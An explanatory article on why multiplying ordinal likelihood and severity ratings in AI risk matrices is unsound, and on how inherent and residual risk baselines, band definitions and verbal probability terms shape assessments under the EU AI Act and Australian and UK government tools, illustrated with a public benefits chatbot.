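# Combining ordinal ratings in qualitative AI risk assessment matrices

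## What risk matrices, ordinal ratings and residual risk are

A risk matrix is a table that combines two judgements about a possible harm, how likely it is and how bad it would be, into a single level of risk. Armed forces and airlines used such tables long before anyone applied them to AI. Organisations that build or buy AI systems now use them to help decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

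Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. A summary might leave out a drug allergy, and a doctor might then prescribe the drug. The hospital's assessors rate the likelihood of this harm as medium and its severity as high, and their matrix gives a high risk. They then plan to have a pharmacist check every prescription against the original record. Taking this check into account, they lower the likelihood to low and leave the severity at high, and the matrix gives a medium risk. They rate the risk twice to judge whether the safeguard reduces it enough for the hospital to go ahead.

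Nobody in this story has said how much less probable "low" is than "medium", so the ratings could be the same whether the pharmacist catches half of the dangerous prescriptions or nearly all of them.

### The basic terms

Risk, in this kind of assessment, is a combination of likelihood and severity. Likelihood is how probable or frequent the harm is over a stated period. The period matters because if one summary in ten thousand is bad, a single patient will rarely be affected, but a large hospital will see bad summaries regularly over a year. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens. The terms vary widely between methods. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) uses the term "impact" and lists eight other names for it, including severity, loss, consequence and threat.

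A mitigation, also called a control, treatment or safeguard, is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. Some methods rate the strength of control as a third factor alongside likelihood and severity. Krisper notes that many leave it out, on the grounds that a lower probability or smaller impact already reflects the control.

Inherent risk is the risk before assessors account for the mitigations under assessment, and residual risk is the risk that remains after they do. In the hospital example, the inherent risk was high and the residual risk was medium. Other protections can still lower the inherent risk. For instance, the doctor may well ask the patient about allergies even without the mitigations under assessment.

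The hospital's matrix might look like this:

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Real matrices are often larger. Krisper reproduces one from the American military standard MIL-STD-882C that crosses five levels of frequency, from improbable to frequent, with four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each of its twenty cells is labelled low, medium or high. With either table, the assessor finds the row and the column and reads off a word, without doing any arithmetic.

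A matrix is a combination rule, a procedure that turns several ratings into one. Many organisations use another, in which they number the levels and multiply or add the numbers. Whether that makes sense depends on what the ratings mean. A label like "high" is an ordinal rating, which gives a place in an order but not the distance or ratio between places.

### What each kind of scale permits

The term "ordinal" comes from a classification that the psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He wanted to settle a dispute in a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens attributed the disagreement to the word "measurement". He defined it as any assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and then asked what one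 can legitimately do with the numerals under each rule.

His answer depends on what an observer can establish about the things. Telling them apart is enough for a nominal scale, and putting them in order gives an ordinal scale. Establishing that two differences are equal gives an interval scale, and establishing that two ratios are equal gives a ratio scale.

| Scale | What the observer can establish | Renumbering that changes nothing | Statistics that become available | Example |
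|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap | Counts, most common class | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a constant and adding a constant | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a constant | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Length, weight, counts |

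Each scale in the table also permits the operations in the rows above it. Celsius is an interval scale, so a rise from 20 to 30 degrees equals a rise from 30 to 40, but 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20 because the zero point is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 104, and 104 is not twice 68.

For Stevens, a statistic is permissible only if it is invariant under every renumbering that the scale allows. Suppose five assessors rate the severity of one harm as low, medium, medium, high and very high. The median is medium under every such renumbering, but the mean can move to a different level even though the assessors' ratings stay the same. If the levels from very low to very high are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3.4, which is closest to medium. If they are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the mean is 6.8, which is closest to high.

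Stevens also offered a practical check. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values, it is not even an interval scale. For example, if low, medium and high are numbered 1, 2 and 3, squaring gives 1, 4 and 9. The squared numbers still put harms in the same order, which is the only information the original labels gave.

### Why "high times low" has no meaning

A harm's ratings of "high" likelihood and "low" severity can't be multiplied as words, because no product of "high" and "low" is defined. Krisper observes that the multiplication seems reasonable once high is written as 3 and low as 1, because 3 × 1 = 3 is valid arithmetic. But replacing the words with numbers adds no information about the harm.

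The numbers do add something, and changing them shows what it is. Krisper collects several numberings for a five-level scale that runs from very low to very high. Here is what five of them imply about "high" and "low":

| Numbering of the five levels | Low | High | High × low | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
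| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

All five numberings keep the levels in the same order, so they represent what the assessor said equally well. But high is twice low in the first, three times low in the second and four times low in the last. In the third it is minus one times low, which is impossible for probabilities but does no harm if the numbers only record an order. Whoever picked the numbering chose these ratios, not the assessor, and Krisper thinks people mostly make such choices for convenience.

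Multiplying ratings relies on the ratios between levels, which nobody measured. Adding them requires only that the steps between levels be equal, but nobody measured the steps either. As a result, a product or a sum can give the smaller of two risks the higher score.

Multiplying probability by loss is meaningful when both are measured on scales with a true zero. A probability of 2% is then twice a probability of 1%, and a loss of €50,000 is five times a loss of €10,000, whatever the units. The product is the expected loss, so a 2% chance of losing €50,000 has an expected loss of €1,000. The familiar formula "risk equals probability times impact" relies on such measurements, so it is not justified when an organisation applies it to ranks.

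Using a lookup table instead of numbers only partly avoids the problem. If one harm really is higher than another in both likelihood and severity, it is the larger risk. But if one is high in likelihood and low in severity and the other is the reverse, order alone can't show which risk is larger. The hospital's matrix rates both medium, but somebody had to make that judgment because it doesn't follow from the order of the ratings. The table at least makes the judgment visible, so a colleague can dispute it.

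Krisper concludes that organisations should drop risk matrices and quantify everything. Under Stevens's own rules, researchers strictly ought not to take means of ordinal data, but he thought that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose", because averaging often leads to fruitful results. He held that the error depends on how unequal the steps on the scale are. His defence is fair where researchers can check their results. A psychologist who averages test scores, for example, can find out whether the averages predict anything. Assessors who rate a rare harm from a new AI system may wait years for a single case, so they have much less evidence that their arithmetic works.

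### Where AI rules ask for these judgements

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, legally requires judgements of this kind. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk as "the combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition doesn't specify how to combine them, so either multiplying them or using a lookup table would satisfy it.

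The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the main duty, which applies to high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and systems that fall under the product-safety laws in its Annex I. The provider, usually the developer, must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The duty covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce.

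Paragraph 5 requires the measures to leave both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system at a level "judged to be acceptable". A system with forty hazards might meet this requirement for each hazard and still carry too much risk overall.

The Act prescribes no combination rule for either part. Article 9 contains no scale or matrix and does not set the point at which a risk becomes acceptable. Paragraph 8 comes closest to giving a number. It requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand. The hospital's supplier could use such a test to measure how often summaries omit an allergy, which is useful evidence about likelihood. The provider still has to decide how to weigh that frequency against the severity of the harm.

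Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, interprets the choice of "acceptable" risk as deliberate, with legislators tolerating some side effects in return for the benefits of innovation. Article 27 of the Act separately provides for an assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights, but Mantelero finds no method there either. He calls the design of models for assessing such risks the "elephant in the room" of the Act.

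Technical standards may eventually fill part of the gap. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes a risk management standard, EN 18228, that puts safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. This orders mitigations by preference but doesn't provide a rule for combining ratings. The standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

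Article 9 does not bind anyone yet, partly because the EU's legislators postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But if such systems are intended for public authorities, their providers and deployers (the organisations that use them) must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The definition of risk has applied since February 2025.

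### The running example: a benefits-advice chatbot

A public body pays benefits to people who are out of work, ill or caring for relatives. It wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer claimants' questions about which benefits exist, what the conditions are, and which documents to send and by when. Human case handlers will still decide the claims.

Whether Article 9 would cover this chatbot depends on what it does. In draft examples for the Act's public-benefits category, the European Commission counts a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application, because the answers influence the decision. Another example, a system that matches people with suitable support services and pre-fills their applications without evaluating eligibility, falls outside the category. This chatbot looks closer to the high-risk example if it tells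 a particular claimant "you qualify" and passes that result to the case handler, and closer to the other if it only explains the rules. The examples could still change, because the Commission plans to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a privacy-software company.

The public body has reason to assess the chatbot whatever its legal class. Its main worry is that a wrong answer will cost someone money. The chatbot might tell someone entitled to a benefit that they are not, and they might never claim it. It might also tell someone who is not entitled that they are, and they might later have to repay what they received. The mitigations the body is considering are to restrict the chatbot to passages from its official guidance, have staff review a sample of conversations each week, and show claimants a notice asking them to confirm the advice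 with a human adviser before acting on it.

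## Setting the inherent risk baseline

The public body can't tell how much its mitigations help until it has rated the chatbot's risk without them. This is hard because the body will add the chatbot to a service that already has safeguards. Claimants can ring a helpline, case handlers check every claim, and anyone refused a benefit can appeal. The supplier may also sell the chatbot with a setting that makes it decline questions it is likely to get wrong. The inherent risk rating depends on which of these safeguards the assessors include in the baseline.

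Assessors can choose from at least three baselines. A no-controls baseline excludes every safeguard, including the helpline and the appeals process. A standard-controls baseline includes the body's usual controls but excludes any specific to the chatbot. An as-designed baseline includes the chatbot as the supplier delivers it, within the existing service, and excludes only the new measures under assessment.

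### One mitigation, three baselines

Suppose that 100,000 claimants use the chatbot in a year, and that the body is assessing just one mitigation, the restriction to passages from official guidance. With the restriction and every other safeguard in place, 300 claimants a year lose money because of a wrong answer. These invented figures show how the baseline changes the apparent effect of the restriction:

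| Baseline | Safeguards counted as already there | Claimants losing money, before | After | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| Standard controls | Helpline, case handlers' checks, appeals | 1,000 | 300 | 70% |
| As designed | The same, plus the supplier's setting | 600 | 300 | 50% |

The restriction is the same in every row, but only the as-designed baseline isolates its effect, because nothing else changes between before and after. Measured against the no-controls baseline, the reduction also includes the effects of the helpline, the checks, the appeals and the supplier's setting. If the body calls more than 2,000 cases a year high and fewer than 500 low, the rating falls from high to low against the no-controls baseline and from medium to low against the other two.

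The residual figure is 300 throughout because the example assumes that someone can count the cases. Assessors of a new system usually can't, so they often start from the inherent risk and subtract the mitigation's estimated effect. An error in the baseline then carries over into the residual risk. Suppose another public body reports that the restriction cut its losses by 94%, measured from no controls. If the first body applies that percentage to its own standard-controls figure of 1,000, it will expect 60 claimants to lose money instead of 300, because it has counted the effect of the helpline, checks and appeals twice, once in the 1,000 and again in the 94%.

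### Australia's change of baseline

The Australian government has tried two baselines. Its Digital Transformation Agency, which sets digital policy for the federal government, tested a draft AI impact assessment tool with 21 agencies in late 2024. Officials using the form, published as *Threshold assessment*, had to rate nine kinds of risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments". If every rating was low, they could skip the full assessment. They could also count controls that were only planned, and change the controls until the ratings came down to low.

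Under those rules, a harmless system and a dangerous one with promising safeguards could get the same rating and leave the process at the same early point. For the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* required a later residual rating for risks rated medium or high, but a low rating that relied on planned safeguards would not trigger that step.

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as a challenging part of the form. The agency attributed this to officials having to judge the risks and the effectiveness of the treatments at the same time, which made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely.

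The pilot doesn't show how often this led to a wrong rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports 43 assessments. Of these, 22 ended at the first stage as low risk, and only two produced a high rating. It suggests that agencies may have rated some riskier systems as low, but attributes this to unfamiliarity with AI risks, not to the baseline.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has changed the baseline in its AI impact assessment tool. The DTA's *Inherent risk assessment* defines inherent risk as the risk before any new controls, with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place. Officials can still bring a rating down to low by changing what the system is for or what it does, but the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) no longer lists changing the controls as a way to do so. Officials now account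 for mitigations at the end of the assessment. The DTA's *Use case review and next steps* asks them to list each medium or high inherent risk, the measures against it, and how those measures affected the residual rating. A high inherent rating also requires the agency assessing the system to place it under a governance body, however good the safeguards are.

This is an improvement, but the definition doesn't list the standard controls. One agency might treat a supplier's built-in filter as standard while another treats it as a new mitigation. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is even less specific. Teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then compare the result with the risk they are willing to accept before they plan any treatments. The scoring instructions don't specify which existing safeguards to count. A British team and an Australian team could agree on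 every fact about the chatbot and still give it different inherent ratings.

### Dangerous capability "absent mitigation"

Companies that build the most capable AI models face the same choice when they decide which abilities are dangerous. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "critical capability levels", which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The phrase remains in version 3.1, issued in April 2026.

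A no-controls baseline is easier to defend for an AI developer than for a benefits office, because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's monitoring. But the baseline still depends on what counts as a mitigation. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, refers to heightened risk both "without additional mitigations" and "absent mitigation measures". Suppose the developer has already trained a model to refuse to help with weapons. Under the first wording, testers could leave the refusals in place, since the training isn't additional. Under the second, they would have to remove or bypass the refusals, and they might measure a much more dangerous model.

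Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, so the baseline moves as competitors release new models. They warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. Once a rival has released a model that helps attackers, a second model with the same ability adds little risk by this measure, even though the public is no safer than before.

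### The audit risk model

Financial auditors were using the term "inherent risk" by the 1980s, and they put it into a formula. *The development and evaluation of risk-based audit approaches*, a thesis on the history of such methods, traces the formula to an earlier model by Elliott and Rogers. It concerns material misstatements, which are errors or frauds in a company's accounts large enough to change the judgment of someone relying on them. For one to survive an audit, it has to arise in the first place, the company's own controls have to miss it, and then the auditor has to miss it too. The formula has one factor for each step:

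audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, the US standard that applied from 1984 to 2010, defines inherent risk as an item's susceptibility to material misstatement, "assuming that there are no related controls". (The PCAOB oversees the auditors of US public companies.) Cash, for example, has a higher inherent risk than a stock of coal because it is easier to steal. The word "related" keeps the baseline manageable because an auditor assessing cash sets aside only the controls over cash, and doesn't have to imagine a company with no locks or managers. The current definition, in *AS 1101*, also excludes only related controls.

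A current standard on sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, works through the formula with probabilities. It splits detection risk between two kinds of check: analytical procedures, such as comparing figures with what the auditor would expect, and detailed tests of individual items. In one case the auditor sets inherent risk at 100%, judges that the controls miss half of all material misstatements, and judges that the analytical procedures miss 30% of what remains. The auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, so the detailed tests can miss at most

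0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33, or 33%.

Out of 100 material misstatements, the controls would let 50 through. The analytical procedures would miss 15 of those 50, and the detailed tests would miss 5 of those 15. The detection risk is therefore 0.3 × 0.33, or about 10%.

The baseline affects how much work the auditor must do. If the auditor set inherent risk at 50% instead of 100%, the detailed tests could miss 67% of the misstatements that reached them, and a much smaller sample would suffice. Under the older PCAOB standard, auditors therefore needed an appropriate basis for any figure below the maximum. They had to use the maximum when assessing inherent risk would take more effort than it saved.

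In the audit risk formula, inherent risk times control risk is the closest equivalent to residual risk in an AI assessment, since detection risk concerns the auditor's own checks. The formula has no factor for severity and instead covers only misstatements above a chosen size. All its factors are therefore probabilities, so multiplying them makes sense.

### What auditors objected to

Multiplying the factors doesn't require them to be independent, although the main objection to the formula is that it treats them as if they were. The product is correct if each factor is the probability of a failure given that the earlier failures have already happened. The PCAOB defines the later factors this way, but it also calls the risks "independent". The product goes wrong when an auditor judges each factor separately.

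In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Richard Dusenbury, Jane Reimers and Stephen Wheeler imagine two firms with identical controls, of which firm A is inherently riskier than firm B. An auditor who looks only at the controls will rate control risk the same at both firms. But the controls are more likely to fail at firm A, because there are more material misstatements to catch there.

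Suppose the auditor puts control risk at 20% for both firms, and inherent risk at 80% for A and 20% for B. Multiplying the two gives 16% for A and 4% for B. If A's controls actually fail 40% of the time, its figure should be 32%, twice what the auditor calculated. An assessment of the chatbot could underestimate the risk in the same way, because a confusingly worded benefit rule makes the chatbot more likely to give a wrong answer and the staff member reviewing the conversation more likely to miss it.

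Auditors seem to allow for some of this. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave eight cases to 124 senior auditors and managers and found that those who rated inherent risk higher tended to rate control risk higher too. The three researchers in the Journal of Accountancy also found that auditors adjusted later ratings based on earlier ones. The researchers concluded that auditors need not automatically set inherent risk at the maximum to protect themselves. Neither result shows that auditors adjusted by the right amount.

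The older standard also let auditors rate the factors in words, on a range from minimum to maximum. With these ratings, auditors still know that they can accept less detection risk when inherent and control risks are higher, but not how much less. As with likelihood and severity in a matrix, they can't tell from order alone whether a high inherent risk with a low control risk is worse than the reverse.

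Converting low, medium and high to 1, 2 and 3 makes the problem worse. Every factor in the original formula is at most 1, so multiplying by control risk cannot raise the figure. With ranks, a medium control risk doubles the score and even the best controls leave it unchanged, so the result can no longer be read as the part of the inherent risk that got past the controls.

### Whether to rate inherent risk at all

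Some risk analysts would drop the no-controls baseline. Many of them use FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for estimating the monetary value of losses from cyberattacks and similar events. In the FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, a practitioner recounts asking people who rate inherent risk to describe their business with no controls. None could, because every description still included staff rules, technical protections and many other controls.

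The same article compares a bank's treasury with its staff cafeteria. A cafeteria with no controls would have no hygiene, food storage rules or hiring checks, and it could kill people, even though most people would say the treasury has the higher inherent risk. If almost everything is high risk without controls, the rating doesn't help anyone set priorities.

In practice, people estimating inherent risk leave out some controls and keep others without noting which. Slabotsky's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds* describes clients who had done this, and passes on a proposal from Jack Jones, the creator of FAIR, to use the current level of risk as the baseline. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* recommends something similar, arguing that the usual method compares one guess with another. Jones later accepted that defining inherent risk as risk without controls was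 too well established to displace. In *A Solution for Measuring Inherent Risk*, he suggests measuring it by the worst case. For a ransomware attack on a company with no backups, that means a 100% chance of losing the whole value of the business. He concedes that many other scenarios would produce the same loss, so this version also does little to distinguish one risk from another.

The best reason to keep an inherent rating is that it shows how much depends on the safeguards. For example, the public body might run two chatbots, both with a low residual risk. One gives office opening hours, and the other advises on eligibility and is low risk only because staff catch its mistakes. If a budget cut ends the staff review, the eligibility chatbot becomes dangerous, and the managers who made the cut could not have predicted this from the residual ratings alone.

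If current risk is the baseline, this warning disappears over time. Once the chatbot is running, the restriction to official guidance becomes an existing control. At the next review, the inherent risk would be 300 cases a year instead of 600, even though there would still be 600 without the restriction. A new manager might see the low figure and decide the restriction is unnecessary.

The FAIR Institute article offers a better solution, in which analysts first estimate the risk with every control in place, then repeat the estimate without the most important controls, removing them one at a time or in groups. This shows what each control contributes without requiring analysts to imagine the system with no controls at all. The objection therefore rules out the no-controls baseline for most systems, but not comparing risk with and without particular controls. The method takes more work than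 a single rating because it needs numbers, or at least a separate judgment for each control that analysts remove.

### What to write down

The Digital Transformation Agency tells officials to document their key assumptions and to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain. For the baseline, the most useful assumption to document is the list of controls that the inherent rating counts. The public body's entry might read:

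> The inherent risk is that about 600 claimants a year, out of 100,000 users, lose money. This figure includes the effects of the helpline, case handlers' checks, appeals and the supplier's setting for declining questions. It excludes the effects of the restriction to official guidance, the weekly staff review and the notice to claimants. Without the supplier's setting, the figure would be about 1,000.

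A reviewer can check this entry against the service. If the helpline closes, or the supplier changes the setting in an update, the reviewer knows the inherent rating no longer holds. The entry should also give the evidence for each figure and note whether each control is working or only planned. When setting the residual rating, the assessors should keep everything on the first list fixed and add only the measures on the second. At later reviews they should keep the restriction on the second list, even after it has become routine.

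## Defining the levels of likelihood and severity

The public body's baseline entry gives a number of claimants, but its rating form uses levels. Before anyone can fill in the form, the body has to decide how many levels each scale has, what each level covers, and over what period and for whom it measures likelihood. These choices can move the same harm from the bottom of a scale to the top.

### The period and the unit of exposure

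The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* suggests five levels of likelihood: rare (under 5%), unlikely (5% to 20%), possible (20% to 50%), likely (50% to 80%) and almost certain (over 80%). It doesn't specify the period these percentages cover or the unit of exposure (the thing that has, for example, a 5% chance of going wrong).

Suppose the chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation in 10,000. For a single conversation, the probability is 0.01%, which is level 1. For the whole service over a year of 100,000 conversations, the probability of at least one such answer is 1 − 0.9999^100,000, or more than 99.99% if the errors are independent, which is level 5. Two assessors who agree on the chatbot's error rate could therefore choose opposite ends of the scale. The time period has a smaller effect but can still change the level. A steady risk with a 10% chance of occurring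 within five years has about a 2% chance of occurring in any one year, so it is level 2 over five years and level 1 over one year.

The unit also determines whose exposure counts. Mantelero splits likelihood into probability, which is the chance of an adverse outcome, and exposure, which is the extent to which the people at risk could be affected. He measures exposure against the group the system could reach, so if an AI system allocates aid to families with three or more children, he considers those families and not the whole population. An assessor who follows him and also defines severity as the total loss across everyone affected counts the number of people twice.

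Established engineering standards have the same problem. Krisper describes the exposure scale in ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. Engineers can read the scale either as how often a dangerous situation arises or as the share of driving time it takes up. One level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation that arises eight times a year doesn't fit either level well. According to Krisper, a difference of one level in a borderline case can halve the development effort.

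### The number of levels and their spacing

A scale with many levels looks almost continuous but is harder to use. Krisper notes that an even number of levels removes the neutral middle, so every rating has to fall on the high or low side. Most scales in this field have five levels, but the spacing between levels matters more than their number. The table compares the toolkit's bands with two schemes from Krisper, interpreted here as percentages, and with the bands of the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of dangers facing the country. The table takes the Register's bands from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021).

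| Level | Toolkit | Linear | Logarithmic (tenfold steps) | National Risk Register (fivefold steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | 0–20% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 5–20% | 20–40% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 20–50% | 40–60% | 0.1–1% | 1–5% |
| 4 | 50–80% | 60–80% | 1–10% | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 80% | 80–100% | 10–100% | Over 25% |

A linear scale divides the range into equal parts. A logarithmic scale multiplies by a fixed factor at each step, which suits quantities that vary over several orders of magnitude. The toolkit's scale is neither, because its bands are widest around the middle and narrowest at the bottom. Even at the bottom, they are too wide to separate rare events from very rare ones.

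A 4% chance is level 1 on the toolkit's scale and level 3 on the register's, so a department that uses both cannot compare its AI risks with its other risks by level. With only five levels, the designer has to choose which differences in likelihood the scale will not show. Logarithmic spacing also hides some large differences, since an 11% chance and a 99% chance are both level 5 on the tenfold scale.

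### What the lowest band hides

Range compression means giving the same level to risks of very different sizes. On the toolkit's scale, a 4% chance and a 0.004% chance are both level 1, although the first is a thousand times larger. If the harm would cost £20,000, this hardly matters, since the expected losses are £800 and 80p. If it would cost £1 billion, the expected losses are £40 million and £40,000. A developer could make such a harm a thousand times more or less likely without changing its rating.

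The most severe AI harms often fall in this part of the scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of various AI catastrophes by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The toolkit would call all of these forecasts "rare", though the highest is 35 times the lowest.

Their own study asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see their peers' answers and reasons, and can then revise. The panel's estimates were much higher than the tournaments', partly because the study set a lower threshold for catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for instance, compared with 800 million in one tournament). But compression affects these figures too. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years from competition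 between AI developers at 16.6%, falling to 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. This cuts the estimate by more than half but leaves the risk at level 2 on the toolkit's scale. The estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to 12%, but that risk drops from level 3 to level 2 because the estimate crosses the 20% line.

A reasonable defence of a wide lowest band is that assessors can rarely tell very small probabilities apart. A team that runs 60 independent tests without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.004%, the team would need about 75,000 tests without a failure. Drawing finer bands doesn't supply that evidence. For a harm that would cost £1 billion, however, it is important to know that the team can't say how far below 5% the probability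 is, and a rating of level 1 alone leaves this out. Krisper makes the wider point that a level doesn't record the assessor's uncertainty. Someone who thinks a probability lies anywhere between 0.01% and 10% still has to choose one level.

The top likelihood band also groups very different cases together. At least one claimant is practically certain to lose money in a year whether the total is 300 or 5,000, so both cases are level 5.

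### Severity in the toolkit

Appendix 3 of the toolkit sets out five levels of impact on the organisation, its staff, the people who use its services, and its reputation. These are some of the scales:

| Level | Financial loss | Cost to citizens | Delay in access to a service | Equity and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 | Under 1 hour | No change |
| 2. Minor | £10,000–£50,000 | £1,000–£5,000 | 1–4 hours | Slight negative impact |
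| 3. Moderate | £50,000–£200,000 | £5,000–£20,000 | 4–8 hours | Noticeable negative impact |
| 4. Major | £200,000–£1m | £20,000–£100,000 | 8–24 hours | Significant negative impact |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over £1m | Over £100,000 | Over 24 hours | Severe negative impact |

The limits of the money bands rise four- or fivefold at each step, so these scales are roughly logarithmic, although the likelihood scale is not. Each row also equates very different impacts. A service that people can't reach for two days counts as a catastrophe, as does a loss of £2 million or £2 billion. The toolkit gives no reasons for these equivalences, though a department could perhaps justify them for its own services. For impacts that nobody can count, such as lost trust, the toolkit advises teams to consult experts and stakeholders and agree "a sensible impact score".

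Neighbouring bands also share their limits, so a loss of exactly £50,000 is both minor and moderate. This overlap is easy to fix, but the jump between levels is harder to avoid, because any limit will separate some similar losses, as this one separates £49,000 from £51,000. The toolkit multiplies the likelihood and severity levels, so a small change that takes either rating from 2 to 1 halves the score.

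### The chatbot's scales, and risks A and B

The public body adopts the toolkit's likelihood bands and adds the missing definition of each percentage as the chance that the harm happens at least once in the whole service in one year. For severity, it uses its own wider bands, based on the total that claimants lose in a year when the harm happens.

| Level | Likelihood, whole service, one year | Severity, total loss to claimants |
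|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£100,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £100,000–£1m |
| 4 | 50–80% | £1m–£10m |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £10m |

Its assessors then describe two of the ways in which the chatbot could cost people money. These figures, like the severity bands, are invented.

Risk A is that the chatbot gives claimants a wrong deadline for sending a document, and those who send it late lose part of a payment. The chance of this in any year is 90%. When it happens, 400 people lose £125 each, or £50,000 in all. Risk A is therefore level 5 for likelihood and level 2 for severity.

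Risk B is that the rules for a benefit change and the chatbot keeps applying the old ones, so it tells people they don't qualify when they do. The chance of this is 10% a year, which is level 2 for likelihood. When it happens, 2,000 people lose £2,500 each, or £5 million in all, which is level 4 for severity.

Over many years, A affects an average of 360 claimants a year and B affects an average of 200, so together they account for most of the 600 in the body's baseline. The expected loss is £45,000 a year from A and £500,000 a year from B.

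With the toolkit's own severity bands, the assessors would have had to guess whether "cost to citizens" meant the cost to each citizen or to all of them together. A is major and B is catastrophic by total cost, but A is negligible and B is minor by cost per person.

The steps on the body's two scales still differ in size. Each step up in severity multiplies the loss by about ten, while going from the middle of likelihood level 4 (65%) to the middle of level 5 (90%) multiplies the probability by only 1.4. Krisper warns that doing arithmetic with the levels treats both steps as equal.

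### How people read the words and the axes

Numerical bands help only if the people using a rating have them in mind. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested this with reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The panel officially defines "very likely" as a probability of more than 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" as less than 10%.

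The researchers showed 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some with the probability word altered, to 223 volunteers from a university community. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the panel had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the table of official meanings. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside each probability word, either the official range or a narrower one.

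When the text gave no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official range. Printing the ranges reduced this to 41%. The errors tended towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% without numbers, the same as for "unlikely". With the range printed next to the term, the median was 17%, still above the official limit of 10%. A manager who reads "very unlikely" on a risk form may therefore imagine a probability several times higher than the assessor meant.

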